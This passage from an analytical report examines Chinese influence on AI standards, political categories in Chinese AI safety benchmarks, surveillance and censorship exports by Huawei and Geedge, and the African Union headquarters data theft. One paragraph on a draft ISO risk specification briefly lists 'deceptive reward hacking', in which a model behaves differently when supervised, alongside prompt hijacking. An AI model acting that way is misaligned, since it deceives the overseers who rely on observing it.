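Chinese standards officials are open about wanting more influence. In July 2025, the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 planned to submit more proposals, take leading roles on governance, trustworthiness and data, and turn Chinese standards into international ones. By December, SESEC had concluded that China treats AI standards as a core tool of industrial and technology policy, meant to build a self-sufficient domestic industry and influence technical norms abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a broader charge, that China is trying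 to recast the rules, norms and institutions of AI governance around "Beijing's authoritarian interests".

Sheehan and Feldgoise had argued in 2023 that Washington misunderstood how standards bodies work. They don't regard the Chinese Communist Party as trustworthy. Their point is that a bad standard has to clear two obstacles: a committee must pass it, and companies must then choose to use it. Engineers from many countries have to agree on the text, and if a faction does force through a poor one, the industry can usually ignore it. (The ITU's texts are a partial exception, since some governments copy them into regulations.)

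The US standards agency, NIST, had asked for comments on whether China was exerting undue influence over standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise also read the submissions of fifteen private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations. Only one organisation described an instance of undue Chinese influence, while two more said that the concern existed. Standards professionals told them much the same in private. Exceptions included a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report of two telecoms meetings at which Chinese participants received orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

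Fifteen submissions is a small sample, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that companies may have kept quiet for fear of trouble in China or an overreaction in Washington. Most of the material also predates the surge in standards work on generative AI. Still, the later records from SC 42 fit their account fairly well. Since 2023, Chinese experts have gained posts and projects through ballots in which other countries could vote against them.

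The two Carnegie positions can both be right, because the 2026 one is mostly about what China wants and the 2023 one is mostly about what it has obtained. If both are, the 2023 article's advice to gather better data on manipulation and help American engineers take part in standards bodies is still sound. Standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that expelling China from these bodies would probably destroy the international system, which American exporters also need.

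Sheehan and Feldgoise worry that China could get a domestic standard through a weak international body, then impose it at home as an "international" standard, which world trade rules favour, and so disadvantage foreign companies. They see this risk at the ITU. SC 42's voting rules make the tactic harder to use in that committee, though not impossible.

### The draft on generative AI

TS 25568, a specification on the risks of generative AI, is the best current test of whether political content can enter an ISO text. China's standards administration (SAC) proposed it in April 2024, with An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. The outline in SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) has eight objectives, including human autonomy, fairness, security, privacy and copyright, and preventing catastrophic harm.

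Most of the outline would be familiar to anyone who has read a Western safety framework. It covers models that make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons or that help with hacking, prompts that hijack a model, and invented facts. It also includes "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to behave differently when people are supervising it. The form relies heavily on existing ISO standards and compares sixteen of them with the proposal one by one.

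One line in the outline is different because it requires, under the heading of accuracy, that generated content "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". Chinese regulations use a similar phrase, requiring alignment with "core socialist values", as ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes. In practice, the Party decides what those values are. "Mainstream social values" could mean core socialist values in Beijing and something else in Oslo. The requirement also has no obvious place under accuracy, since a true statement may be very unpopular. A passage under fairness, however, calls for content to reflect "various preferences in society" and not make everyone's views alike.

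This is a real but small example of what critics fear. The line comes from a June 2024 outline that is open to comment, in a working group with an Irish convenor. The committee draft did not go to members until 8 May 2026, about nine months later than the Chinese proposal had planned, according to the entry *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* at the Serbian standards institute (ISS). A delegation that dislikes the phrase can ask for its removal, which would be a better use of its time than objecting to the whole project.

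In December 2025, Chinese experts discussed a national standard on the same subject, which drafters from Alibaba Cloud had based on the ISO framework. An Alibaba Cloud expert said the ISO text's technical specifications were unlikely to suit China directly. SESEC reported that the changes would be too large for the national standard to count as an adoption of the international one. Many at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard before ISO finished its own.

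The expert did not say which parts would change, so the reason may not be political. But if Chinese drafters had written China's domestic rules into the ISO text, they would hardly need a separate version. The more likely danger is that companies will have to satisfy two diverging sets of rules on the same subject.

### Political content in Chinese safety rules

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) write in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese officials have treated model safety primarily as a matter of regime security. Chinese rules cover what data developers may train on, what models may generate, and which registrations and reviews a service must complete before launch. If other countries copy those rules, Chinese companies will already comply, while American companies will face extra costs and awkward political choices.

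Critics' clearest example is the AI Safety Benchmark run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The benchmark scores models in several categories. One of them, "content safety", includes "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model that discussed Taiwan's status as freely as a foreign newspaper does could presumably lose safety points. A buyer who saw only the overall score would not know whether a model got a low mark for helping people make weapons or for discussing history frankly.

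The test is strong evidence about practice within China, where models censor such subjects. The claim about foreign countries is a forecast, and Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that the outcome is not settled. Evidence for it would be a government outside China that had adopted the political category or required a developer to pass a test containing it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, also argue that China is exporting its model of AI governance, and they see the main danger as restrictions on speech.

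Wong and Fedasiuk also point to the emphasis on safeguarding national sovereignty in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Chinese authorities released in September 2025. The framework is guidance rather than law. It lists countermeasures for AI risks, including the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The main reply to Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is that much of what Chinese bodies call AI safety is also on Western lists. They concede part of this, noting that China and the United States are both dealing with copyright in training data and content unsuitable for children. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), thought that international forums were converging on a shared set of risks, including threats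 to biosecurity, cyberattacks and effects on people's autonomy.

The overlap means that a government can adopt the rest of the Chinese tests without the political category, though it doesn't make that category harmless. Tests for weapons risks and tests for political obedience need different questions, and neither technically depends on the other. A country could use Chinese work on the loss of control and reject the part about sensitive politics, just as it could use an American test for cyberattacks without adopting American views on free speech. Separating the tests takes some expertise, however, and the ministries most likely to accept a ready-made Chinese package have the fewest people who can do it.

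Wong and Fedasiuk still want the United States to take part in multilateral work on AI governance and shape the results, even if much of China's own engagement turns out to be for show.

### The academy's offer abroad

Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the same academy launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, inviting organisations around the world to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. Their one-sentence account mentions no test criteria, so it doesn't show whether the academy is exporting its "sensitive politics" category or has dropped it.

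The Chinese mirror committee said in July 2025 that it would promote its AI benchmarks for international adoption. China also published three national standards for large language models that year, its first national framework for evaluating them. SESEC notes that the standards are meant to support the country's rules on generative AI, which require "core socialist values". Siemens was the only foreign company to help write any of them, and it worked on two. If Chinese officials offered these tests abroad unchanged, other countries could end up applying China's political criteria as part of a routine quality check.

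Chinese companies can also promote a standard as international without an ISO ballot. In 2024 Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent joined OpenAI and Nvidia in producing standards for generative AI and large language models through the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit body, according to the South China Morning Post. The companies presented the standards in Geneva as the first global ones of their kind. The project is a poor example of Chinese political control because two American companies were involved, but it shows that a text can be called a global standard without any country having voted on it.

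A partner could settle most of the doubt about the academy's initiative by asking for the test questions and the answers that count as safe. If some of the questions are political, the partner could still use the other tests, provided the academy reports a separate score for each category.

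## Surveillance and censorship systems sold abroad

Chinese companies have sold policing and censorship systems to foreign governments for well over a decade. They made these sales without the facial recognition standard that the ITU abandoned in 2021, and mostly before China had any plan for governing AI worldwide. Critics of Chinese leadership rely heavily on two examples: "Safe City", a camera network sold by the telecommunications company Huawei, and the internet filtering equipment of Geedge Networks, a much smaller firm whose internal files leaked in 2025. Some governments have clearly used Chinese systems to pursue opponents or censor the internet, but any connection to China's governance proposals is much less clear.

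### Safe City

Safe City is a package that Huawei sells to police forces and city governments. NDTV described it in 2019 as a network of cameras and sensors "nominally aimed at improving public safety". The cameras send images to a data centre, where software reads number plates and compares faces with a watchlist. Matches appear on screens in a command centre, where officers also take emergency calls and can see the nearest patrol on a map. Much of the system's daily work is therefore unrelated to politics.

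Many buyers pay with a loan from a Chinese state bank. The Export-Import Bank of China, for example, financed the system in Islamabad. Such loans let a police force install equipment it could not afford outright, and they usually require the borrower to use Chinese suppliers.

Huawei has advertised large falls in crime, but at least one of its claims is doubtful. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the think tank CSIS checked the company's figures for Kenya in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019). Huawei had reported that crime fell by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its system covered. Kenya's police recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and an increase in Mombasa. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the cameras.

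The best-known allegation of political abuse concerns Uganda and Zambia. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei technicians had personally helped both governments spy on opponents. In Uganda the target was Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition politician. After a government surveillance unit failed to get into Wine's encrypted messages, it asked the Huawei staff working with it for help. According to The Chronicle's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*, they used an Israeli company's spyware to break into his WhatsApp group, and the police arrested Wine and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, technicians reportedly helped officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who criticised the government.

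The *Journal* relied on senior security officials who had worked directly with the technicians, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Wall Street Journal claims Huawei Technologies staff helped Zambia & Uganda*. Klein's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents* reports that Huawei and both governments rejected the story, and that a lawyer's letter to the newspaper called it "neither a fair nor a responsible representation" of the company's business. Tredger's *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa* (2019) notes that the *Journal* found no evidence that Huawei executives in China had known of the spying or approved it.

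The officials are fairly credible because admitting to spying on their own country's opposition does them no good. But they describe a supplier's staff doing a favour for a customer, not a Chinese government programme, and their account has little to do with cameras. Better evidence about Safe City itself came after Wine's arrest during an election campaign in November 2020 set off deadly protests in Uganda. The police said they were using their $126 million Huawei camera network to track down people who had taken part.

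Serbia bought a similar product, which has met more resistance there. In 2019 the interior ministry announced plans to install 1,000 Huawei cameras at about 800 places in Belgrade. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, campaigned against them, and the data protection commissioner found that the ministry's privacy assessment did not meet the legal requirements. In 2021 and again in 2022, the government withdrew a draft law authorising biometric surveillance by the police after public criticism. The cameras stayed up, so a later government could still use them for biometric surveillance. Even so, a regulator and a campaign group obstructed the most intrusive part of the system, whereas Uganda's police answer to a president who has held power since 1986.

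### Trade in surveillance AI

Testing whether Chinese sales differ from other countries' requires data on more than a handful of countries. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which a company sold surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, to a buyer in another country. They started with the sources behind a 2019 index of AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, added deals from company websites and news reports, and then searched for sales by 2,878 surveillance companies listed in a financial database. Software extracted the exporter, importer and year of each deal, and a person checked the result.

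China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For "smart city" systems alone, China had 158 deals and Germany was second with 124. The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies. It counts a country as a mature democracy if it scores 7 or more on Polity, a widely used scale of political regimes from −10 to 10, and otherwise as an autocracy or weak democracy.

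| Surveillance AI exports | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deals, 2008–2021 | 238 | 211 |
| Countries supplied | 83 | 57 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

China's lead in the number of deals is small. The two exporters differ more in who their customers are, although Chinese companies also sell widely to democracies. Mature democracies average 18.2 surveillance AI deals each in total, compared with 8.5 for other countries.

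Rich countries buy more of most technologies, so the economists compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, which cover fields such as robotics and genomics. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of a trade link = β₀ + β₁(exporter is China) + β₂(product is surveillance AI) + β₃(both) + controls

The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₁, which measures whether China is more likely to export advanced goods in general, is close to zero. β₃, the additional likelihood when the product is surveillance AI, is 47 percentage points. That figure is so large partly because the estimate compares China with the rest of the world, and most countries export no surveillance AI. The United States has the second-largest figure, more than ten points lower.

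Using a similar model of Chinese exports alone, Beraja and colleagues estimated that autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, compared with mature democracies and with other Chinese technology. The same estimate for American exports was −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Chinese estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 2 to 42 points. Controlling for legal system and religion hardly changed it but widened the margin enough to include zero.

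They also tested two other explanations. Chinese aid does not account for the pattern, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy. American companies' own restrictions do not account for it either. Of the 23 American firms in the data, Microsoft, IBM and Google have limited such sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018, but the pattern is still present, though smaller, in deals from before that year.

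In earlier research, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies that won police contracts, which gave them access to large sets of government data such as street camera footage, developed more products and became more likely to export. Part of China's advantage abroad therefore seems to come from surveillance at home, which may support the critics' case.

### Unrest, repression and the limits of the study

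Autocracies and weak democracies also tend to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. The economists measured unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports worldwide, and compared each country with itself over time. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. They found no such rise one or two years before or after. Arms purchases from China followed a similar pattern, but the economists found no such pattern for mature democracies, American surveillance AI, or China's other advanced exports.

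Beraja and colleagues read this timing as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. That seems plausible, but city-wide systems take time to negotiate, and some of the deals may have been under way before the unrest began. GDELT's definition of unrest is also broad, covering verbal demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases then make a country less free. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections from 2005–2007 to the end of the period. The economists suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", and do not claim that the equipment caused the decline. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a decline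 of about the same size, though the estimate is less certain. Of the 21 countries that bought a lot from China during unrest, 1 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 others, but a gap that size in so few countries could easily be chance.

The data come mostly from announcements, so secret contracts are missing. American firms might be less willing to announce sales to autocracies, but excluding the United States from the comparison gave very similar results. The data also don't show how buyers used the equipment, which is a more basic limit. The database includes a Bosch security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao as well as Huawei's Safe City in Laos.

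In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), a study of Huawei's projects around the world, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter come closer to measuring these effects. They found that Huawei technology made digital repression easier in autocracies but not in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws and institutions that punish abuse. The contrast between Uganda and Serbia fits that finding, although Serbia is not a strong democracy. The finding also gives governments with strong courts and regulators less reason to fear this harm at home, but people in countries without those institutions remain exposed to it.

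### Why governments buy

In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), written for the Brookings Institution, the American political scientist Sheena Greitens counted more than 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. She attributed this partly to China's strategic interests and the market power of its companies, and partly to conditions in the buying countries. Governments and cities wanted help with crime and public order, and they bought the platforms despite knowing of the security and privacy concerns. Her findings correct a common version of the argument that China spreads digital authoritarianism, which treats buyers as passive recipients.

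Demand of this kind weakens the claim that China exports its political model, since a mayor worried about robberies may have no interest in that model. The supplier still bears some responsibility. The officers in Uganda already wanted to read Wine's messages, but according to the *Journal* they could not do so until Huawei's technicians helped.

The buyer's motive also affects which remedies would work. A government that buys cameras because of crime may accept an alternative with better safeguards if the price is reasonable. A government buying them during mass protests probably won't, and if one supplier refuses, it will go to another.

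### The Geedge files

Geedge Networks sells equipment for filtering a whole country's internet. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. In September 2025 a hacktivist group published more than 100,000 internal Geedge documents, including source code, project records and messages between staff. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that had studied the files before their release, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. It also found that Geedge was developing similar systems inside China, including in Xinjiang, and worked closely with a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

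The main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom operators install in their networks. It can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. It works roughly like this:

1. **Reading the packet.** An ordinary router reads only the address on each packet of data, much as a postal worker reads an envelope. The gateway also examines what is inside, a technique called deep packet inspection.
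2. **Guessing at encrypted traffic.** Most traffic is now encrypted, so the device usually cannot read a message or a web page. But the first packets of a connection often reveal the name of the website, and the size and rhythm of later ones can give away which application is in use. That is how a filter can recognise a virtual private network (VPN), which people use to get around blocks.
3. **Applying a rule.** The device compares the result with the operator's rules. It can then let the connection through, slow it down or cut it off.
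4. **Keeping a record.** Because the operator knows which subscriber is using a connection, officials can look up who visited a site or used a VPN.

InterSecLab's list of capabilities, reproduced by OSnews, also includes locating mobile phone users in real time, analysing network traffic in one area during a protest, giving users reputation scores based on what they do online, and infecting their devices with malware. A gateway in an operator's network covers every customer, unlike a camera network, which covers only the streets where cameras are installed. In Myanmar, the system was monitoring 81 million connections at once, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*.

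A feature's presence in the company's files does not prove that every customer uses it, and some listed features may have been prototypes or sales talk. The basic filtering is well established, though. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) ran the leaked firewall code and studied how it interprets traffic and applies blocking rules, so the evidence for filtering no longer depends on the company's description of its own product.

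The leaked files show that Geedge supplied the governments of Ethiopia, Myanmar and Kazakhstan, one of its first customers, with technology they had not had before, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). All three already censored the internet, and Ethiopia and Myanmar had resorted to shutting it down. A filter lets a government block VPNs and selected sites while banks and businesses stay online, so it can keep censoring for months with less economic damage. The word "spreads" is easier to justify here than for Safe City, because a private company with roots in China's own censorship system sold foreign governments much of that system's capability.

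Pakistan, by contrast, already had a national internet filter before it turned to a Chinese supplier. The filter was built with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. The United States put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in February 2024 for "facilitating human rights abuses", but the company had already left Pakistan in 2023, according to Lantern (2025), a maker of anti-censorship software. The Chinese company Geedge replaced it, and Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a system that combines Geedge's products with the older equipment.

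### Buyers that joined WAICO

All four governments that InterSecLab identified are founding members of WAICO. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan and Pakistan among the signatories in Shanghai on 16 July, and two other Xinhua reports confirm Ethiopia and Myanmar. The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes all four and also shows whether the countries in the Huawei cases are founding members.

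| Buyer | Chinese system | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Geedge filtering | Founding member |
| Ethiopia | Geedge filtering | Founding member |
| Pakistan | Geedge filtering; Safe City in Islamabad | Founding member |
| Myanmar | Geedge filtering | Founding member |
| Serbia | Safe City in Belgrade | Founding member |
| Zambia | Huawei equipment; alleged help with spying | Founding member |
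| Kenya | Safe City in Nairobi and Mombasa | Founding member |
| Uganda | Safe City in Kampala; alleged help with spying | Not among the 37 members listed in August |

About one in seven UN members signed in July, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all four of Geedge's known customers did. An obvious explanation that doesn't involve censorship is that governments with close economic and political ties to China are more likely both to buy from Chinese companies and to join an organisation that China founds. Brazil, South Africa and Senegal are also founding members, and none is a known Geedge customer.

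Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar bought their filters before WAICO existed, so membership cannot have led to those sales. Membership does not prove general loyalty to China either. Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI and chip supply chains (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). The United States evidently did not consider Kazakhstan's Chinese filter or its WAICO membership a reason to exclude it.

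The list does give reason to worry about how WAICO will treat surveillance. Several founders run national internet filters, and companies from China, the host, build such filters, so the organisation is unlikely to adopt strict rules against filtering. Members that want such rules will probably have to seek them in other organisations.

### Western, Israeli and Japanese suppliers

Most of the individual practices in these cases have counterparts outside China. The spyware in the Ugandan story was Israeli, and Sandvine sold Pakistan its earlier filter. Feldstein's 2019 index found facial recognition and other surveillance products from NEC, a Japanese company, in 14 countries. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) reports that the index also found AI surveillance in use in 51 per cent of advanced democracies, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies. These figures show that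 the trade is common, but they don't measure abuse, and wealthy countries can afford more equipment.

European public money has also paid for police databases. Privacy International's *When Spiders Share Webs* examines the West African Police Information System, an INTERPOL programme that the European Union funds. Documents the campaign group obtained show that one of the system's purposes was to curb people's movement within a region whose governments had agreed to let them move freely. Privacy International considers the system a threat to the right to privacy and criticises INTERPOL for failing to prevent abuses. Woodhams (2019) also pointed out in *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* that Western companies were selling spyware in Africa while attention was on Huawei.

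Some of the Chinese examples also involve Western companies or investors. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American firms, including IBM, had helped design and equip police surveillance in China over a quarter of a century. Geedge used a licensing tool from a subsidiary of Thales, the French defence group, to limit how long customers could use its software, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Thales replied that Geedge's software did not need the tool to work. In Myanmar, Geedge's hardware was in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider that had received Danish, Norwegian and British investment. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

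These counterexamples refute the simple argument that selling surveillance tools disqualifies a country from leading on AI governance, since that would also rule out the United States, Israel, France and Japan. They are weaker evidence against the comparative argument that China's record is worse. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese sales go disproportionately to autocracies and American ones do not, and Geedge's links to the Great Firewall's founder and to a state laboratory are closer than any government link in the Sandvine case.

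After Sandvine was exposed, the United States blacklisted the company on human rights grounds, even though it came from an allied country, and removed it from the list later in 2024 after it promised reforms. No comparable Chinese action against Geedge is publicly known. When Sandvine left Pakistan, Geedge replaced it and filtering continued, so the withdrawal of a Western firm has limited effect unless Chinese suppliers are also restrained. That would be a reason for governments to raise surveillance exports with China in international talks, which is difficult if they avoid those talks.

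### What governance texts and training add

InterSecLab thinks the sales are already a form of governance. It says China promotes its model of control to other states in the name of "digital sovereignty", and that Geedge's exports lay the foundation for a federated system of internet governance. In such a system, Chinese companies build the networks' controls, client governments operate them, and the companies use lessons from each country to improve the product for the others. The Jamestown Foundation similarly argues that exporting the equipment also spreads Beijing's norms.

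The claim about lessons is plausible, since any supplier learns from its customers. The claim about norms is less plausible. Pakistan's government filtered the internet with Canadian equipment before it used Chinese equipment, and there is no sign that its view of the state's rights changed in between. Geedge's customers could also run their filters without endorsing a Chinese statement on AI.

Chinese texts could still make such sales easier to defend. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* says suppliers should respect the laws of the countries where they sell AI. That would restrain a company that broke Serbian privacy law, but not Geedge in Myanmar, where the military government makes the law and wants the filter. The initiative also includes a commitment to personal privacy but lets each state decide what that requires. A government objecting to a sale on human rights grounds would find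 little support in the text, and the buyer could reply that outsiders were interfering in its internal affairs.

This is a defect in the proposals, but a modest one so far, because the initiative is not binding and the sales began years before it. It would become more serious if other states accepted the same principle in a treaty, or if a court or trade body used that principle to judge export restrictions.

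WAICO could become the practical link that critics currently lack between China's surveillance exports and its leadership in AI governance. SESEC reports that one of WAICO's three priorities is to match supply with demand and strengthen industrial cooperation among members. If that matching introduced police forces to camera companies or telecom ministries to Geedge, WAICO would be helping to sell surveillance. The published priorities mention neither kind of product.

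Training is the other possible channel, and critics have some evidence for it. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, reported in 2018 that Chinese officials had held courses or seminars on new media or information management for representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it assessed. For *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), an Atlantic Council study, Niva Yau examined Chinese commerce ministry files on 795 training programmes for foreign officials. Yau concluded that Beijing uses such programmes, including those on apparently technical subjects, to promote authoritarian ideas of government.

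Such records show what the organisers taught or hoped to teach. To show an effect, a researcher would have to find a rule or practice that the officials adopted at home because of the course. The Vietnamese and Indonesian examples that ARTICLE 19's Liu I-Chen gave do not establish that link. Training in how to operate a purchased system is easier to connect with harm, because an official who learns to write blocking rules for a Tiangou gateway will presumably use them to block content.

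Much other Chinese training has no connection with control. Most experts at Ethiopia's meteorological institute have trained at Chinese institutions, according to its deputy director, quoted in Xinhua's *Cooperation with China in AI, emerging technologies boosts Ethiopia's tech capabilities* (2026). They studied satellite data and climate forecasting, and visiting Chinese scientists helped them run an early-warning system for severe weather. In Myanmar, an adviser to a foreign policy institute hoped that WAICO would bring AI for pest control, irrigation and rural medicine, according to Xinhua's *China's AI development offers opportunities for Global South countries, says Myanmar expert* (2026). State media have an incentive to choose harmless examples, and both countries also bought Geedge's filters, but learning to read satellite data does not train forecasters in censorship. WAICO's planned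 training places need the same scrutiny course by course, because the total number of places does not show what the students will learn.

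## Networks and data centres built by Chinese companies

The Chinese government built and paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. It handed over the $200 million complex in January 2012, and Huawei supplied most of the computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that servers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Critics of Chinese infrastructure have cited the case ever since. The case is relevant to AI because Huawei now offers to build data centres in which foreign governments would train and run their own models.

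### The African Union headquarters

Anonymous sources inside the AU told *Le Monde* that in January 2017 a computer scientist noticed the servers sending out large volumes of data between midnight and 2 am, and that the transfers had begun when the building opened. Security experts then searched the building and found microphones hidden in desks and walls. The AU bought new servers, declined a Chinese offer to configure them and strengthened its encryption, but told the public nothing for a year.

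China's envoy, Kuang Weilin, dismissed the story as "preposterous and absurd" (DW, *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'*, 2018). The chair of the AU Commission, Moussa Faki, also denied it (Voice of America, *African Union Renews Huawei Alliance After Allegations of Spying*). In 2019 the AU signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered cloud computing, 5G and AI. By then the company had built about half of Africa's 4G networks, and Chinese government loans usually paid for its work on the continent.

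The evidence that the transfers took place is fairly good. The *Financial Times* confirmed the story within days, and a former AU official later told Reuters that *Le Monde*'s article was accurate (Carrier Management, 2020). But nobody has published server logs or a forensic study, so outsiders do not know how the data got out or what it contained.

Huawei's role is much less certain. Danielle Cave, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, identified Huawei as the AU's main technology supplier in The Strategist's *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (2018). Cave did not accuse the company of taking part, but found it hard to see how it could have missed a theft that took place every night for five years. Huawei told the BBC that any leak had not come from its technology, and that its data centre facilities at the AU had no storage or data transfer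 functions. This is difficult to reconcile with Huawei's website, which had advertised that its system "deployed all computing and storage resources in the AU's central data center".

The contradiction damages Huawei's credibility, but it does not show who was responsible for the theft. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) stresses that a security flaw is a backdoor only if somebody put it there deliberately. *Le Monde* reported backdoors in the AU's systems, but no public evidence supports that part of its story. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency, told Congress that the Chinese military could have broken in without Huawei's knowledge or help.

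A second theft was discovered in January 2020, when a Japanese cybersecurity team warned the AU about suspicious traffic leaving its network. AU staff traced the traffic to servers in a basement, where hackers were copying footage from security cameras in offices, corridors and meeting rooms. The hackers hid the theft in ordinary working-hours traffic and paused it at lunchtime. The security company Secureworks saw strong evidence that the group, known as Bronze President, operated from China. CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* leaves open whether the two thefts were linked.

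The servers in the second case were in an older complex across the road from the Chinese-built conference centre. This fits the view in the China Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* that Chinese spies would have found a way into the AU's networks whoever had built the headquarters. If so, choosing another builder makes spying harder but does not prevent it.

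### What the National Intelligence Law requires

The legal argument against Chinese suppliers rests on their duties under Chinese law and does not require proof that Huawei helped with any theft. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, cooperate with, and collaborate in national intelligence work", in accordance with the law, and to keep secret any such work they know about. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, intelligence agencies may ask organisations and citizens for help under Article 14, and Article 16 lets officers enter restricted premises, question people and collect files. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* explains that a related counter-espionage rule treats an unlawful refusal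 to assist as an intention to obstruct the security services.

American officials read these duties broadly. Mike Pence, then vice-president, told the Munich Security Conference in 2019 that Chinese law requires telecommunications companies to give the security services "any data that touches their network or equipment". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US agency, says Chinese security legislation obliges companies and citizens to help all security agencies, but adds that its bulletin is not legal advice.

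Chinese officials reject this reading. Premier Li Keqiang said in March 2019 that the government had not asked and would not ask companies to spy on other countries. In *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the lawyer Edward Lehman said that Pence had "completely misread this law" and that American law was no different.

Huawei used an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to prepare a 37-page legal argument that Chinese law cannot compel it to gather intelligence against its customers' interests. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* reports that the London firm Clifford Chance called the opinion "a sound analysis", but added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions how independent Clifford Chance's advice was, since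 the firm had extensive business in China and a Huawei supplier among its clients.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, accepts that Huawei's lawyers may be right about the law's wording. But he objects that they assume independent courts, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. A company in China could not realistically appeal to a judge against the security services, so the limits written into the law offer it little protection.

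Clarke's argument seems stronger, although Pence overstated the law. Article 7 creates a duty to help when asked, which is narrower than a standing right to all data passing through Huawei routers. But buyers mainly care whether Huawei could refuse a request, and it probably could not. According to NTU's *United States and China trade barbs over Huawei in Africa again*, there is no public proof that Huawei passes private data to the Chinese government. However, the lack of known requests is weak evidence that none were made, because Article 7 requires secrecy and a company that had received one could not lawfully disclose it. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* argues that the law has therefore made even honest assurances useless to the Chinese companies that give them.

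### Huawei's 5G equipment in Britain

Britain spent years examining Huawei's products before it decided to remove them. Huawei owned the centre that examined them, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, but an oversight board that reported to Britain's national security adviser supervised its work. In March 2019 the board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The law firm Skadden noted in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. A later review found "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

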